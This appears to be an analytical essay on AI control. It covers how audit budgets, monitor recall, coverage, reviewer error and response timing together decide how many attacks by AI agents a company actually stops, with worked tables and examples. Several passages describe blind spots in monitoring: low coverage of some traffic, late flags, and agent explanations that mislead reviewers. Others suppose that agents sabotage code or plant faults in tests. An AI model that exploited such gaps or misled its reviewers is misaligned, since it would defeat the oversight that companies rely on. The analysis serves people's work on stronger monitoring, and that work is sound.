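Their main example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its developers might guarantee that, if courts use certain thresholds, the difference in treatment between racial groups will stay below some limit. But a judge decides whether to release the defendant, and judges don't follow the scores consistently. If they overrule the software more often for one group, the guarantee may fail even though the software works as it did in testing.

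In AI control, the reviewer's position is similar to the judge's. A monitor may flag 90% of the attacks in a test, but the share a company stops also depends on who reads the flags, how soon, and what they can do about them.

The criticism applies less fully to control than to fairness. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the court system and has no real meaning for the software alone. Recall is meaningful for a monitor alone, and researchers can measure it, but it is a mistake to treat recall as the share of harm the company will prevent.

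Selbst and colleagues describe a related mistake, the ripple effect trap, which is to ignore how people change their behavior once they have the software. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. A company that trusts its new monitor may give its agents more work, so that people can audit a smaller share of it.

### Letting the audit budget change

Suppose a company's audit staff grows by a share s each quarter and the volume of agent work grows by a share v. If each audit takes as long as before, the share of actions that people can audit after t quarters is:

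affordable share = starting share × ((1 + s)/(1 + v))ᵗ

With staff up 20% and volume doubling each quarter, the affordable share falls by 40% a quarter. A company that starts at 2% can audit only about 0.26% after a year. Other growth rates give these results:

| Staff growth per quarter | Volume growth per quarter | Affordable share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.82% |
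| 50% | 100% | 0.63% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.26% |
| None | 100% | 0.13% |

In the earlier example of a million actions a week, auditing 2% took about 83 people. If the review team grew 20% a quarter, the company would have about 173 reviewers after a year, but its agents would be taking 16 million actions a week. Auditing 2% of those would require more than 1,300 people.

These growth rates are illustrative but not extreme. At OpenAI, the time researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by a little over 20% a quarter in 2026. If the median researcher's spending on AI kept growing at October's pace for three months, it would more than quadruple, though one month is a poor basis for a forecast.

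The number of harmful actions missed can also grow while the method stays at the same point on the chart, because the chart shows only the percentage caught. If ten in every million actions are harmful and the pipeline catches half of them, it misses five a week when there are a million actions a week and 80 a week when there are 16 million.

### Better monitors and AI reviewers

A better monitor can make up for a shrinking budget. For people to read every flag, the monitor's false-positive rate has to fall as fast as the share the budget covers, which in the example drops from 2% to 0.26%, nearly eightfold, in a year. Anthropic achieved a similar reduction in false refusals between the 2025 and 2026 versions of its customer classifiers, so an improvement of this size is possible at least for a well-defined kind of misuse.

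But a company may use a better monitor to catch more harm instead of reducing the workload. Anthropic did this in April, when it accepted three times as many flags to get higher recall on most tests.

AI reviewers can save more human work. A filter that discards 95% of false flags lets the monitor raise 20 times as many without adding human reviewers. At the growth rates in the example, rising volume would use up that gain in about six quarters. The company would then need a second filter that discards 95% of the false flags the first one let through.

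If each filter keeps 90% of the real problems that reach it, 81% remain after two filters and 73% after three. Later filters may do worse, since the first will have removed the easiest false alarms. A copy of the first filter wouldn't help much, because it would make nearly the same decisions.

Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. That evidence may weaken over time. Carlucci and colleagues point out that agents read a company's existing code before adding to it, and also write tests and documentation. Over months, the material reviewers use to judge what is normal increasingly comes from agents. If the agents have a consistent fault, it may become part of the tests that should reveal it. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that this happens, but The Next Web reports that Claude already writes a large majority of the code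 merged into Anthropic's production codebases.

A company's spending on review can be modeled as a choice. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest mix of people and agents that could keep up with the work. The total cost included developers, agents and bugs that reached users. Most kinds of agents needed supervision, which took developers' time and limited how many agents a team could run.

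In the cheapest teams, 61% of the spending on agents went to finding bugs, because bugs that reached users were the largest cost. Teams with less capable agents were not consistently cheaper than all-human teams. Herbold concludes that no single budget suits every team, which is a good reason to doubt that 2% or 10% is right for every company.

Two of Herbold's assumptions make the problem easier than it is in AI control. One is that the agents that review code need no human supervision, so the model leaves out the time people would spend checking their work. The other is that each escaped bug has a known cost. Nobody has a comparable figure for sabotage by an AI agent, and a small review budget will look optimal to a company that underestimates the harm.

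Testing an AI reviewer doesn't have to take more effort as volume grows. A test with 100 planted transcripts is just as precise when the company has 16 million other transcripts as when it has one million. A company could therefore have people read a smaller share of transcripts and still measure recall, although it would have to repeat the tests for new models and new kinds of work. This makes planted tests a better use of scarce human time than having people review a fixed share of ordinary work.

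### Who set the limits and who paid

The earlier cases show what determines an audit budget in practice:

| Case | Who set the limit | What it was tied to | Who paid for false alarms | Were misses measured? | What made it change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal monitoring | The company | A roughly fixed number of readings a week | Researchers, after automated filters | Partly, with planted transcripts | New models and monitors; coverage also grew after the July incidents |
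| OpenAI's internal monitoring | The company | Severity of alerts and tolerance for false pages | The company's computing budget, then on-call staff | Partly, with employee reports and outside tests | The Hugging Face breach |
| Approval prompts in Claude Code | Anthropic, through the default, and users | Users' patience | Users | Yes, with 1,053 testers | Users' approval habits and a better automated check |
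| U.S. Bank | Managers | Number of investigators | Investigators | Yes, until managers stopped the tests | A regulator's examiner |
| TD Bank | Executives | A flat budget | Analysts | Very little | A criminal case |

Each of these organizations set its limit for reasons such as the size of its staff or how often people would put up with interruptions, and none began by deciding how much missed harm it would accept. Researchers who take the limit as given therefore leave out some of the decisions that matter most.

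The tradeoff leaves out coverage. In a control experiment, the monitor usually has access to everything it is required to check, so high recall in the test reveals little about traffic that a company's monitor never sees. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the prompt-reading monitor checked 25% of high-impact commands from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to improve coverage.

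The chart also leaves out how well reviewers work. Counting every audited attack as prevented assumes that the reviewer always recognizes the attack, even when tired or hurried. Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments. Giving reviewers more time might not prevent every mistake. Carlucci and colleagues think an agent's explanation may mislead even a careful reviewer. The explanation arrives with the code, so the reviewer may check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of whether the code should do that at all.

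A correct decision can be useless if it comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues note that a monitor that reads transcripts afterward may flag code only once it is already part of the company's codebase. A test can count that as a catch even if the harm has already happened.

Someone also has to be able to respond to what reviewers find. In Herbold's simulation, a bug that the team finds but doesn't fix reaches users at the next release, just like a bug nobody found. The test continued after OpenAI received the security alert in June, so the alert had the same practical effect as a missed one. Adding reviewers won't help much if the people who could stop the work are too busy or don't understand the findings.

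The measure of useful work counts every lost hour equally, no matter who loses it. Selbst and colleagues give the example of software that screens job applications. If it passes a weak candidate, the employer spends a little more time on an interview, but if it rejects a good one, that person loses the chance. The burdens of AI monitoring can also fall on different people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks visible only across many requests. Customers who wanted Anthropic to keep nothing lose some privacy, even if their work goes as fast as before.

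Useful work is also hard to measure by counting the tasks an agent completes. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 software developers in which autonomous agents increased code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. Much of the extra code apparently waited for review and testing, or never became part of a product. If so, a control method that slows agents down may reduce a company's released work by less than the chart suggests. The study didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to count releases as well as completed tasks.

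Finally, managers may prefer a threshold that hides problems. U.S. Bank stopped testing alerts below its limits when the results showed it needed more investigators. AI developers may have the same incentive, because if they find fewer incidents, they have fewer to report. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that finding incidents is expensive, so looking less carefully also saves money.

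### The case for a fixed budget

Researchers have good reasons to keep the budget fixed. Without a limit, a monitor can raise its recall just by flagging more actions. One that flags half of all actions might catch 95% of attacks, but few companies could use it. Giving every monitor the same limit shows which is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

Better monitors are useful to companies with very different staffing. Researchers can improve a monitor, but they can't make a company hire reviewers or stop a manager from cutting those jobs to save money. They also have little information for modeling a real company, since GovAI knew of only two developers that had published anything about their offline monitoring.

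A model that covers more of the organization isn't automatically more useful. Carlucci and colleagues included managers, reviewers and company policies in theirs, and with their first method alone they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in published safety plans. They could not rank the hazards, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have modeled the system differently. An experiment with a fixed budget leaves out far more, but it gives a result that another team can check.

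Selbst and colleagues accept much of this. They call abstraction essential to computer science and say that including every person and institution would destroy its benefits. They recommend including at least one social element alongside the technical one and stating which parts of the system a guarantee covers. For AI control, that could mean measuring how many planted attacks real reviewers catch during a normal week.

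Pramod and colleagues plan to release the score that each monitor gave each message, so other researchers will be able to repeat the comparison with different budgets and thresholds without running the models again. This answers much of the objection that budgets change, because a company can look up how each method performs at the share of messages it expects to audit next year.

Suppose monitor A catches 80% of attacks at a 2% budget and monitor B catches 60%. But A gives the same top score to 70% of attacks and 1% of harmless actions, so reviewers can't use its scores to choose among them. When the budget falls to 0.26%, reviewers can read only about a quarter of the actions with that score. If they choose at random, they will see about 18% of the attacks. If B can still catch 40% at that budget, it is the better monitor there, and a company that expects rapid growth might choose it from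 the start.

Detecting such a reversal requires a large test. Pramod and colleagues' main set of transcripts for one kind of misuse includes 583 harmless ones. A 10% budget allows a monitor to wrongly flag 58 of them, enough for a reasonable comparison. A 0.26% budget allows only one, so a single unusual transcript could change which monitor looks better. Comparing monitors at the much smaller shares of transcripts that people read at Anthropic would take many thousands of harmless transcripts.

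Those transcripts must also resemble a company's actual work. Pramod and colleagues ran monitors that judge the agent's actions on ten models, and on most of them the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent had immediately refused a harmful request. Suppose a monitor flags 40% of these refusals and has a 2% false-positive rate on other harmless work. If refusals make up 5% of a company's traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 3.9%, almost twice the 2% that reviewers planned for.

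### How the ranking of two methods can reverse

Some omissions lower every method's results without changing which is best. If reviewers recognize 70% of the real problems they see, regardless of which monitor flagged them, the company catches fewer problems than the chart shows but should still choose the monitor with the higher recall. The ranking can change when an omitted factor affects some methods more than others.

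Pramod and colleagues found such a reversal when they took timing into account. They compared monitors on attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. One monitor read the whole conversation and assessed the requests together. Another picked out relevant passages and then scored them. At a 10% false-positive budget, the first caught 95.6% of the attacks and the second 93.2%.

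The researchers then counted a catch only if the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it carried out the final goal. By this measure, the first monitor's result fell to 16.6% and the second's to 49.5%. The first monitor had usually flagged the conversation too early. Many of its flags came just one message before the agent's first harmful commitment, and allowing for this brings its result much closer to the second monitor's.

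Whether an early flag is a problem depends on what the company does with it. If a person will read the whole transcript the next day, it hardly matters which message set off the monitor. But if the system stops the agent at the first flag, an early flag interrupts the work before there is clear evidence of harm. The company's response helps determine which monitor is better, and we would not see this by changing the audit budget.

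Coverage and delay can have the same effect. In this invented example, method A uses a powerful monitor that reads finished transcripts, and method B uses a monitor that needs less computing power and checks the work as it happens. The company has enough computing power to run A on half of its traffic or B on almost all of it. Both methods use the same share of human audits and interfere equally with useful work.

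| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged in the researchers' test | 90% | 75% |
| Attacks in traffic that the monitor covers | 50% | 95% |
| Flagged attacks that reviewers recognize | 70% | 70% |
| Recognized attacks that staff can still stop | 60% | 80% |
| Attacks that the company prevents | 19% | 40% |

The last row is the product of the four above it, which assumes that each percentage applies to the attacks left after the previous step. A has the higher recall, but B prevents about twice as many attacks. Either the difference in coverage or the difference in delay would be enough on its own to put B ahead.

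A company could improve A's result by using it on the riskiest work. If the methods differed only in recall and coverage, A would do better once the traffic it covered contained more than about 79% of the attacks. The July incidents are a reason for caution, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both concentrated their monitoring on work they considered riskier than the tests in which their models attacked outsiders.
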